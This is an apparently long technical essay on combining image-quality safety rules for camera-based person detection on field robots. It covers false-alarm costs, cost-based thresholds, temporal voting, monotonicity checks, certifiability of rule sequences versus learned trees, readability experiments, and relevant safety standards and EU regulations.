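A layer that reproduced these labels perfectly would discard 24% of the images, including 91% of the misses. Discarding 24% at random would remove only 24% of the misses. The trees make mistakes, so they would do worse than a perfect layer. The counts also overstate YOLO's performance, because an image with two people counts as a success if the network found one of them.

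Uptime cost is also a lenient measure. It is based only on images with label 5, because soft boundaries allow label 4, which means "good", to count as warn. A layer that rejected every image with labels 1 to 4 would discard 80% of a sample and still have an uptime cost of zero.

### From lost frames to lost working time

A rejected frame costs a tenth of a second of camera data, but stopping and restarting a robot takes several seconds. If false alarms cause *r* stops per second of driving and each stop takes *d* seconds, the robot loses this share of its working time:

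lost share = r × d / (1 + r × d)

Suppose a camera takes ten frames per second, the layer wrongly rejects 1% of them at scattered moments, and each stop lasts five seconds. Then *r* is 0.1 and the robot loses a third of its working time. At the 13.2% from the earlier example with seven rules, it would lose 87%. If the 1% came in a single 36-second stretch every hour, the robot would lose only about 1%. A farmer can therefore lose very different amounts of working time at the same rate of wrong rejections.

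Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measured the difference in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the simulated car braked when its detector found someone in the danger zone. A monitor also stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if detections in successive frames were inconsistent. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise, then scored the same monitor in two ways. In the table, safety gain is the hazard the monitor removed, residual hazard is the hazard that remained, and availability cost is the operation lost.

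| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and stopped time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks better when measured by frame than by run. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly rejected 6.5% of all frames. Without it, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident. It prevented only half of those accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. The first row implies an alarm on about a quarter of all frames, and a single alarm ended a run, so few runs could last long. A car that resumed driving after a false alarm would lose less than 80% of its driving time, though probably still far more than 6.5%.

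False alarms can also reduce safety. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor checked possible emergency landing zones for a drone. If it rejected them all, the drone would switch off its motors and open a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each zone was scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on where the drone would actually come down, because a wrongly rejected zone may have been the only safe one. A false alarm can also create a hazard by stopping a field robot halfway across a public road.

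### Image quality or detector failure?

YOLO found someone in two thirds of the bad images. Rejecting those 405 images would be a false alarm if the integrity decision is meant to predict detector failure, but correct if it is meant to judge image quality.

The argument for predicting failure is that wrong outputs cause the harm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the incorrect predictions it discards. Many studies instead test whether a monitor recognises inputs that differ from the training data, and the paper reports that these tests do not identify the monitor that catches errors best. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that unusual data can be safe and that familiar data can be dangerous. The 20 misses in good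 airport images are examples of danger in familiar data, and a check on image quality has little chance of catching them.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* also reports an experiment with small photographs, in which the monitor that rejected more wrong predictions also rejected more right ones. The researchers changed the brightness of the test images and tried two monitors that looked for unusual inputs, each set to discard 30% of the training data. One monitor used the internal values of the network that classified the images. Its published scores imply that it rejected 23% of both the wrong and the right predictions, which is no better than rejecting images at random. The other monitor used a separate network that had learned only from the images. It rejected 57% of the wrong predictions and 45% of the right ones.

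One reason to judge image quality rather than detector errors is that many frames contain no people. When a fogged camera faces an empty field, YOLO correctly reports no people. Scoring by errors would count rejecting this frame as a false alarm, even though YOLO might well have missed a person standing there. A layer trained on such frames could learn to treat fog as harmless. Error labels also apply to only one detector, so engineers who replace YOLO have to label the errors again, while image-quality labels, such as those for a covered lens, remain valid for any network.

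The 405 detections are also weaker evidence of lost operation than they seem. The researchers intended the robot to stop if the image was unusable or if there was a person in it, so it would have stopped for those images anyway. The lost operation comes from rejecting images without people, which the counts leave out.

A better target is the probability that the detector would miss a person in an image like the current one. Engineers can estimate it from images that contain people and then apply it to every frame, even empty ones. A foggy frame would then count as dangerous even with nobody in it, but a slightly blurred frame would not if the detector still finds nearly everyone.

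Two recent systems come close to this. In *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI* (2025), Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues measured properties of 1,924 aerial images of people on mostly grassy ground and recorded how well a person detector did on each. They then used an algorithm to learn readable if-then rules connecting the image properties to the detector's performance. When they used the rules to filter out images associated with poor performance, the detector's precision and recall improved.

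*Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for farm machines that estimates how confidently a camera can perform a specific detection task under the current image quality. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the model can alert an operator or trigger another action. Its validation accuracy was about 90%. If it were wrong equally often on suitable and unsuitable images, it would reject about 10% of the suitable ones, but the actual loss of uptime can't be determined from accuracy alone.

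Engineers can also combine several kinds of check. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, arranged three monitors in series around a network that finds runways for landing aircraft:

- The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the limits for a normal approach.
- The next measures brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
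- The last looks for unusual values inside the network, compared with those from its correct detections.

The image check rates four properties of an image and takes the worst result as its verdict. The check inside the network can catch some errors on clear images, but each added monitor can also reject images that the network would have handled correctly.

### Setting the threshold from costs

The cost comparison behind the weighted vote also gives a threshold for the probability *p* that a frame is unusable. The odds are p / (1 − p), so the robot should stop when

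p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

where C_miss is the expected cost of accepting an unusable frame and C_stop is the cost of a needless stop.

In this hypothetical example, a robot earns €90 an hour and a stop takes 20 seconds, so C_stop is €0.50. The chance that someone will be in its path in the next few seconds is 1 in 100,000. If the image is unusable, the detector misses that person a third of the time, as YOLO did in the bad airport images. The engineers value the harm from a collision at €5 million. C_miss is therefore 0.00001 × 0.33 × €5,000,000, or €16.50, and the robot should stop when *p* exceeds 2.9%.

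The result depends heavily on where the robot works:

| Chance of a person in the path | C_miss | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €1,650 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | €16.50 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | €0.165 | 75% |

The same seven verdicts could thus justify a stop in a public park but not in a fenced field. A fixed rule sequence or tree has to use the strictest of these settings everywhere, unless engineers add location as an input or prepare a separate version for each place.

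The formula treats a justified stop as free, just as uptime cost does. But a stop for a dirty lens takes as long as a needless one. If every stop costs €0.50, the robot should stop when *p* is above C_stop / C_miss. This hardly changes the threshold in the second row (3.0% instead of 2.9%), but in the last row the ratio is about 3, so the robot would never stop, even with its lens completely covered. Few engineers would accept that, because it rests on an estimate of 1 in 10 million, which is hard to check.

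Calculations like this show the assumptions, but they do not determine how much risk is acceptable. The 2019 study notes that functional-safety standards do not specify an acceptable level for perception performance either, which leaves the decision to the developer. A developer can first set a maximum miss rate, then use costs only to choose among the schemes that meet it.

### Waiting for several bad frames

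Voting over time spares the robot stops for brief false alarms but lengthens its stopping distance. If the robot waits until several frames in a row are bad, its stopping distance at speed *v* is

v × (waiting time + reaction time) + v² / (2 × deceleration)

The table uses ten frames per second, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², all chosen for illustration. False alarms affect 2% of usable frames. In the second column they are independent from frame to frame, while in the third each has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. Both columns show stops per hour of camera frames.

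| Bad frames in a row | False stops per hour, independent | False stops per hour, persistent | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | Stopping distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 706 | 144 | 1.4 m | 7.25 m |
| 2 | 14 | 115 | 1.6 m | 7.75 m |
| 3 | 0.3 | 92 | 1.8 m | 8.25 m |
| 5 | almost 0 | 59 | 2.2 m | 9.25 m |
| 10 | almost 0 | 19 | 3.2 m | 11.75 m |

If false alarms are independent from one frame to the next, waiting for three frames nearly eliminates them and adds little to the stopping distance. If they persist, as in front of the smooth wall, waiting for ten still leaves 19 false stops an hour. Engineers therefore need to measure how long false alarms last in continuous recordings. The YOLO trial cannot show this because its random samples don't preserve the sequence of frames.

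The distances also hold only if the rule returns bad on every frame once the fault has begun. If each frame instead has an independent 90% chance of a bad verdict, it takes an average of 19 frames to get ten bad ones in a row. At 5 m/s, the extra nine frames add 4.5 metres. Requiring ten bad frames out of the last twelve would be less sensitive to a single ok verdict.

How long the robot can safely wait before braking depends on what it last saw clearly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a safety requirement that compares a robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. The last trusted camera frame can be used in a similar way. If it showed that the next ten metres were clear, a robot moving at 2 m/s could drive for another 4.3 seconds and still stop in time, provided that nobody entered its path. If a person just beyond those ten metres were walking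 towards it at 1.5 m/s, it would have 1.9 seconds. With the same person approaching, a robot moving at 5 m/s would have to brake immediately and might still not stop in time, because it would need 7.25 metres to stop and the person would cover another 4 metres while it did.

### What the warn verdict is for

The robot can gain time by slowing down at the first doubtful frame and stopping only if the problem persists. Slowing from 5 m/s to 2 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 7.25 to 1.4 metres. It also helps if the detector can recognise a person at five metres but not at twenty. If mud covers the lens completely, the robot still cannot detect anyone at the lower speed, but a collision would do less harm.

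The cost calculation shows when warn deserves a response of its own. In the example with €16.50, suppose the robot normally drives at 5 m/s and slows to 2 m/s for 20 seconds. It loses 60% of its work in that time, or €0.30, compared with €0.50 for a stop. If slowing down prevents 80% of the expected harm, and each response costs the same whether or not the frame is usable, the cheapest choices are:

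- to carry on while *p* is below 2.3%
- to slow down between 2.3% and 6.1%
- to stop above 6.1%

If slowing down prevented only half the harm while losing 60% as much work as a stop, either carrying on or stopping would always be better. A warn region that makes the robot slow down is therefore worthwhile only if the lower speed removes a larger share of the harm than of the work. The YOLO trial did not test slowing down, because one of its policies trusted warn images and the other rejected them.

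The robot can also respond to a warn decision by relying more on its lidar, but this saves working time only if the lidar can take over the task. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. An emergency braking system may need to stop for the pedestrian but only slow down slightly for the vehicle, and stopping for every object would be too conservative. A field robot that falls back on such a signal may have to stop for tall weeds and fence posts as well as people. It could keep working almost normally in an open field but might hardly move between rows of fruit trees.

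## Can a certifier check the combined decision?

Before developers sell a machine for use among the public, a certifier from outside the team usually has to approve its safety layer. The certifier reads the documentation and program code and judges whether they comply with the relevant safety standards. According to *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems*, certification requires developers to pair the control software with written requirements so that a reviewer can see what the software is meant to do. The paper adds that in related industries, certification can take more than half of the resources for developing a new safety-critical system, so a scheme for combining verdicts that is quick to check saves money.

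### What the reviewer has to establish

The reviewer needs to know which hazard each condition addresses to judge whether the condition is too strict or too lenient. The reviewer also needs the decision for each of the 2,187 possible verdict patterns, including those for which no photograph exists. When the developers revise an approved scheme, the reviewer must either find out which decisions changed or repeat the whole review.

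| Method | Hazard behind each condition | Decision for every pattern | Effect of a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of | The hazard of whichever rule returns bad | Obvious from the formula | A new rule can only make decisions stricter |
| Rule sequence | Engineers can write it beside each line | Depends on the order of the lines | One new line can change many patterns |
| Decision tree | A path of several tests may match no hazard | Each pattern ends in exactly one leaf | Retraining can replace most of the tests |
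| Weighted vote | Each verdict has a weight, but no combination has its own reason | Requires adding up the weights | One new weight can change many patterns |
| Graph neural network | The learned numbers have no meaning that a reviewer could name | Requires running the network | Retraining can change any decision |

A computer can list every decision that each of the five methods would make if the inputs are few and discrete. The perception monitors that Antonante and colleagues tested in a driving simulator used 18 pass/fail tests. If nothing else varies, even a graph neural network can receive only 2^18 = 262,144 different inputs per snapshot, so a program can run it on all of them. But the list doesn't show why the network made each decision, so a reviewer who finds a wrong one can't trace it to a line that needs correcting.

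A list of decisions is most useful for comparing two schemes. The table below compares worst-of with the printed top-down sequence, which uses worst-of as its default.

| Worst-of decision | Top-down decision | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| bad | ok | 50 |
| warn | ok | 14 |
| warn | bad | 80 |
| unchanged | unchanged | 2,043 |

The reviewer can start with the 64 patterns for which the sequence is more lenient. The first row contains the fogged pedestrian. If the engineers add "and no rule is bad" to the accepting line, a second comparison shows 50 changes, all from ok to bad. The reviewer can then approve the revision without rereading the rest.

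These counts weight every pattern equally, although some occur constantly and others hardly ever. Engineers should therefore also run the same comparison on recordings to see how many frames each change affects.

The developers can also use the list to check the program the robot runs. A reviewer may approve a readable sequence or a tree diagram, but a generator then translates it into code and can introduce errors. If the finished code gives the approved decision for all 2,187 patterns, the reviewer does not have to trust the generator for this step. The formulas that produce the verdicts still need separate tests, because they work on images and nobody can test every image.

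### When a worse verdict gives a better decision

A combination is monotone if a worse verdict can never produce a better decision. This property is useful to check because the check requires no labelled images and a violation is hard to defend. For example, a combination that isn't monotone could make a robot stop in front of a slightly blurred pedestrian but drive on when the blur gets worse.

The top-down sequence can do exactly this if engineers add an eighth rule, such as a check for raindrops on the lens. Suppose CA bottom, CA top, BF and FB are ok, and the other four rules return warn. The line "four rules warn" holds, so the decision is bad. Then the lens mists over further and FR changes from warn to bad:

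| | CA bottom, CA top, BF, FB | BN | OF | Raindrops | FR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ok | warn | warn | warn | warn | bad |
| After | ok | warn | warn | warn | bad | ok |

Only three rules now return exactly warn, so the first line no longer holds. The other two rejecting lines do not hold either, because they require a warning from a CA rule and both CA rules are ok. The accepting line holds because both CA rules, BF and one other rule are ok, so the robot drives on.

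This cannot happen with the seven published rules. The accepting line needs four ok verdicts, which leaves only three rules that could warn, and the rejecting line needs four warnings. The sequence is therefore monotone, but only because there are seven rules, a number that appears in none of its lines. An engineer could break monotonicity by adding an eighth rule, without changing any line of the sequence.

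With eight rules, the sequence accepts 75 patterns in which four rules are warn or bad and at least one of them is bad. In 15 of these, the new raindrop rule is ok and the original seven rules alone would have led to a bad decision. Adding the raindrop rule turns these rejections into acceptances because its ok verdict satisfies the requirement for "one further rule".

Engineers can repair this by changing "warn" to "warn or bad" in the rejecting lines. Then, if a rejecting line holds, it still holds when any verdict gets worse. The accepting line depends only on ok verdicts, so a worse verdict can never make it start to hold. With the rejecting lines first and worst-of as the default, the sequence is monotone for any number of rules. But it still accepts the fogged pedestrian, so a monotone scheme is not necessarily safe.

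Taken literally, the published formula for "four rules warn" can also be satisfied by only two warnings. It requires the first rule to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the fourth, but the first and third could be the same rule, and so could the second and fourth. The researchers surely meant four different rules. A program that followed the formula literally would break monotonicity even with seven rules. If FR and OF warned and the rest were ok, the program would reject the frame, but if FR then turned bad, it would accept the frame.

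A person could easily overlook either problem, but a short program finds both. It takes each pattern, makes one verdict one step worse and checks that the decision does not improve. Each of the seven rules has two such steps, and the other six rules can form 729 patterns, so the program makes 7 × 2 × 729 = 10,206 comparisons. Checking single steps is enough because any larger deterioration is a series of them. Eight rules would require 34,992 comparisons, and twenty would require about 46 billion, which is slow but possible.

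A weighted vote is easier to check. It is monotone if each rule's weight rises from ok to warn and from warn to bad, so checking seven rules takes 14 comparisons. Weights from a small sample can fail this test. Suppose OF returned warn on 6 of 33 unusable training images and 10 of 170 usable ones. Suppose it also returned bad on 1 unusable image and on 8 usable ones, the latter because the robot was standing still. The warn verdict then has a weight of 1.1 and the bad verdict a weight of −0.4, so a picture that seems frozen would count as evidence that the camera is working.

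Learned trees can have the same defect. Take two leaves from an invented tree, both for frames on which BF is ok:

| Leaf | Usable | Unusable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR is warn | 4 | 8 | bad |
| FR is bad | 7 | 5 | ok |

The seven usable images in the second leaf could be pictures of smooth walls. Each leaf's decision follows the majority of its images, and the leaves make 9 errors in total. But a robot using this tree would stop when its lens began to mist over and start again when the mist thickened.

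An algorithm for monotone trees prevents this by disallowing splits that would put decisions in the wrong order, or by changing the leaves' decisions afterwards. In this example, it could make both leaves accept, with 13 errors, or both reject, with 11. Rejecting in both leaves makes two more errors on the training images than the original decisions did, but all 11 are false alarms, whereas the original leaves missed five unusable images.

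A tree that uses raw numbers has too many possible inputs to list, but each leaf covers a range of values for every rule, so a program can compare leaves instead. The engineers first reverse the scales of FB, FR and OF, for which low values are suspicious, so that a higher number always means a worse image. An accepting leaf conflicts with a rejecting leaf if, for every rule, the accepting leaf's range extends above the bottom of the rejecting leaf's range. Some accepted image is then at least as bad on every rule as some rejected image. A tree with 20 leaves has at most 190 pairs to check.

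Monotonicity assumes that a verdict gets worse as the fault does, which is not always true of image rules. A very dark picture may contain so much sensor noise that FR measures the noise as fine detail and returns ok. Engineers can test for this by darkening or blurring a good picture in small steps and recording the verdicts.

The decision on the perception output as a whole should be monotone, but the diagnosis of each component need not be. In the earlier example with three modules, the probability that the lidar was faulty was at least 42% when only its comparison with the camera failed. It fell to under 6% when the comparison of the camera with the merged list also failed, because the fault was then probably in the camera. An extra failed test can therefore justify trusting the lidar more.

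### Reading a learned tree

*Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* favours decision trees because a reviewer can trace an image from the first test to its leaf. But it considers handwritten rules based on expert knowledge the best way to convey information to a reviewer, and would keep them for expressing specific safety goals.

Following an image through the tree helps investigators learn why the robot accepted a particular frame before an accident. A certifier, however, has to judge every frame the tree could accept, and so must read every accepting leaf. A balanced tree with 32 leaves contains 31 tests, with five on each path. Writing each path as a separate rule would produce 160 conditions.

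Some simple conditions also require very large trees. "At least four of the seven rules return warn or bad" takes one line in a rule sequence, but a tree that asks about one rule at a time needs 70 leaves. Similarly, a best-of-seven series in sport, which ends when one side has four wins, can unfold in 70 ways. With 203 training images, each leaf would have about three images, and pruning would remove most of the leaves. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a tree that expresses this condition, and a reviewer would hardly recognise the condition if it did.

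The tests in a tree need not correspond to hazards either. The algorithm picks whichever test best separates the labelled images, and it may choose BN in one training run and BF in the next because the two rules carry almost the same information. The drawing then looks different even though most decisions are the same. A small shift in one cut near the top of the tree can also change many decisions by sending frames to different leaves, while the drawing looks almost the same. Comparing drawings is therefore a poor way to review a retrained tree. If the tree uses verdicts, the reviewer should compare the old and new decisions for every pattern of verdicts. If it uses raw numbers, a program can list the regions where the old and new leaves overlap and their decisions differ.

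Engineers can make the hazard question manageable by limiting the tree to perhaps eight or ten leaves and writing a reason beside each. The reason for a rejecting leaf is the fault it detects. The reason for an accepting leaf must explain why no listed fault could make a person invisible in the frames it covers. If the engineers cannot explain this, they can change the leaf to bad and measure how much working time is lost. The resulting learned tree has a written justification and is close to the tree-inferred rules, but it keeps the cuts the algorithm found.

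### Experiments on readability

The case for short, explicit rules depends on the assumption that reviewers understand them better than ordinary code. In their paper on the seven image rules, Ingibergsson and colleagues hypothesized that such rules make it easier to comply with safety standards.

The group also set out to test the readability of ViSaL, the language in which engineers write the rules. *Experience report* (Ingibergsson, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes an iterative process meant to lead to a randomised controlled trial comparing ViSaL with a general-purpose programming language. The four-page paper concentrates on the pitfalls the researchers identified and possible solutions for future experiments. The work is useful preparation for a trial and led to improvements in ViSaL, but it is weak evidence that certifiers read ViSaL more accurately than general-purpose code.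 The paper on combining the rules calls for further studies of understandability.

One difficulty is defining readability. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2018) called it easy to agree on but "extremely hard to specify". Jones pointed out that understanding also depends on the reader's knowledge of the subject, their fluency in the language and the choice of variable names. In the image rules, a certifier who has never worked with cameras may understand "largest dark area" but not "CA bottom", even if the condition is one line long.

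Experiments with other languages are more informative. In *Readability of Domain-Specific Languages*, Klanten, Hanenberg and colleagues compared two ways of writing the rules that determine an expression's type, such as number or truth value. One was a formal notation with the conditions above a line and the conclusion below it, and the other was Java, a general-purpose language. Twelve computer science students worked through 64 tasks, in which they had to pick the correct type for a randomly generated rule and expression. They took about 1.9 times as long with Java and made more errors. Students had often complained that the formal notation was unnecessarily complex, so their complaints were a poor guide to how well they could read it.

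Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025), in *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?*, tested how well 57 people understood programs that process data in several steps. The participants were no faster with the specialised language, but they gave significantly more correct answers. The published statistics are consistent with 24 cases in which only the answer for the specialised language was correct and 5 in which only the answer for the other language was correct. Accuracy matters more than speed in a safety review, because a certifier who misreads a condition may approve a dangerous scheme.

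Klanten and colleagues summarise earlier results, which also mostly favour specialised languages. In an experiment by Kosar and colleagues with 35 programmers, the average success rate was 37.6% higher with a specialised language for user interfaces than with ordinary code. Johanson and Hasselbring tested 40 people on a language for marine ecosystem models and measured 61% higher correctness and 31% less time.

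It is less clear whether conditions without a fixed order are better than step-by-step instructions. Uesbeck and colleagues found that 58 participants took longer with a more declarative style in C++ than with ordinary loops, while Mehlhorn and Hanenberg found the opposite in Java with 20 participants. Davulcu and colleagues added a way to write database queries in steps, and 24 participants needed 52% of the usual time to write them. A rule sequence combines both styles, because each line is a declarative condition but the reader has to keep the order in mind. None of these experiments shows whether this mix makes a rule sequence easier or harder to review than a tree.

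They also tested different skills from the one a certifier needs. Participants wrote code or worked out what existing code does, whereas a certifier has to notice what is missing, such as the checks that the accepting line in the top-down sequence leaves out. A better experiment would give reviewers a list of hazards and a scheme with a hidden fault, written as a rule sequence, a tree or a decision table, and count how many find the fault. If 50% of reviewers found it with one notation and 80% with another, the experiment would need about 36 reviewers per notation to have a good chance of confirming the difference. Recruiting that many would be difficult because professional certifiers are scarce.

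### Does transparency cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that simple, interpretable models often perform about as well as complex, opaque ones when the data has a modest number of good, meaningful features. Rudin also argues that when many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. For example, CORELS, an algorithm for finding optimal rule lists that Rudin helped to develop, produced a list of three rules that predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system with a questionnaire of more than 100 questions.

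The combination of image rules is a favourable case for this argument because its inputs are seven quantities that engineers chose for their meaning. If the combination uses only the verdicts of one frame, there is also a simple proof. A neural network that takes seven verdicts as input can receive only 2,187 different patterns. Engineers can run it on every pattern, write the results in a table and use the table instead, with the same accuracy. The opaque network therefore has no advantage on the robot, though it may have helped the engineers find a good table. The remaining question is how much accuracy they lose when they shorten the table to a list or tree that a person can read.

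The proof does not apply to raw numbers. Verdicts are easier to name and to check exhaustively, but trees that used raw numbers performed better in the 2019 comparison. Part of that lead may have come from badly chosen thresholds, so better verdicts could narrow the gap. Algorithms that search for the best small tree can also help. Vidal and Ferry report a modest lead for optimal trees, which may let engineers use a smaller tree without losing accuracy.

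Rudin's argument does not extend easily to the detector that the safety layer protects. YOLO works on hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which means much by itself, and no short rule list over pixels recognises people nearly as well. It is therefore reasonable to put a transparent safety layer around an opaque detector, but the certifier can learn from that layer only which conditions make the robot treat its camera as unreliable. The layer does not explain why YOLO missed everyone in 20 good airport images.

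Developers can measure how keeping a decision tree small enough to read affects the number of faults it misses on their own machine. They could train the best tree with 4, 8 and 16 leaves, plus one without a size limit, and compare the missed faults at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the unlimited tree misses three fewer of the 218 unusable images in an airport test set than the eight-leaf tree. That difference of 1.4 percentage points is well within the margin of error of about 4 points, so it would be a weak reason to give the certifier a tree that nobody can read.

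### What standards and laws require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The 2010 edition of its software part highly recommends an impact analysis for every modification at all four levels. A list of the verdict patterns whose decisions have changed is well suited to that analysis. The standard also recommends that developers trace each safety requirement to the software and back. This tracing is easier for a handwritten line than for a leaf in a tree.

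The same part lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A fixed tree that rejects frames does not correct faults, so the entry does not clearly ban it, but developers would have to argue this to their certifier. The case against a model that keeps learning while the robot works is stronger. *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* rejects neural networks that do this because functional safety requires a code review, and a model that changes afterwards is no longer the one the certifier approved. A tree that kept learning would have the same problem.

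ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the gap between functional safety and artificial intelligence. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II covers technology that does not fully fit those standards, but for which other methods can provide the necessary evidence.
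- Class III covers technology for which no known methods are sufficient.

A small, fixed tree over verdicts probably belongs in Class I, because a reviewer can check every decision it can make. A graph neural network more likely belongs in Class II. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that makes decisions in the safety function, such as a learned tree running on the robot, from AI that developers use only as a tool, such as a tree they study to write rules by hand. The tree-inferred rules therefore have a regulatory advantage that their test scores do not reflect. TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is designed to add requirements.

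For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by inadequate perception or decision-making, even when nothing is broken. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the program code to the data and tools. A certifier would therefore also examine the 406 labelled images, the person who labelled them and the software that grew the tree.

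Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers already have a permitted error rate for the AI component. They argue that, for cars that drive without supervision, the standards do not explain how to derive this rate from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. They also say that perception fundamentally conflicts with ISO 26262, which expects developers to resolve every error they find. No current system can always detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within 1 metre, however much its developers improve it.

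This conflict affects the safety rules but not the logic that combines their verdicts. FR will always misjudge some images, so its developers need statistics to show that it errs rarely enough. The combining logic is finite, so engineers can find and fix every pattern of verdicts for which it gives the wrong decision. They can therefore give the certifier a complete check of the logic and a separate statistical estimate for the rules, rather than a single score for both.

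Standards for particular machines may also set performance tests. Drafts of ISO 18497 for farm machinery and ISO 17757 for earth-moving machinery included measures of how well a machine detects obstacles. Critics of such tests showed that a neural network could reliably detect the standard test object but be unable to detect people. Passing the test would then be weak evidence of safety, and a certifier would still need evidence from images of people taken under the faults on the hazard list.

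From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for a safety function. A handwritten rule sequence clearly falls outside this category. A tree that is learned from data and then fixed is harder to classify, so its developers should settle the question with the assessment body early. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after the machine is on the market, which manufacturers must keep available for five years after each upload.

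The EU's AI Act places further duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, control of the training data, technical documentation and automatic logs. Under its July 2026 amendment, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The duties that apply vary with the product law, so manufacturers have to check which ones cover their type of machine.

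The Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Worst-of and a top-down sequence should therefore not count as AI, while a learned tree probably does. Rules that an engineer wrote after studying a tree are a borderline case, although the robot runs only what the engineer wrote. The distinction matters less for a robot that detects people with YOLO, because the detector is an AI system however the engineers combine the verdicts.
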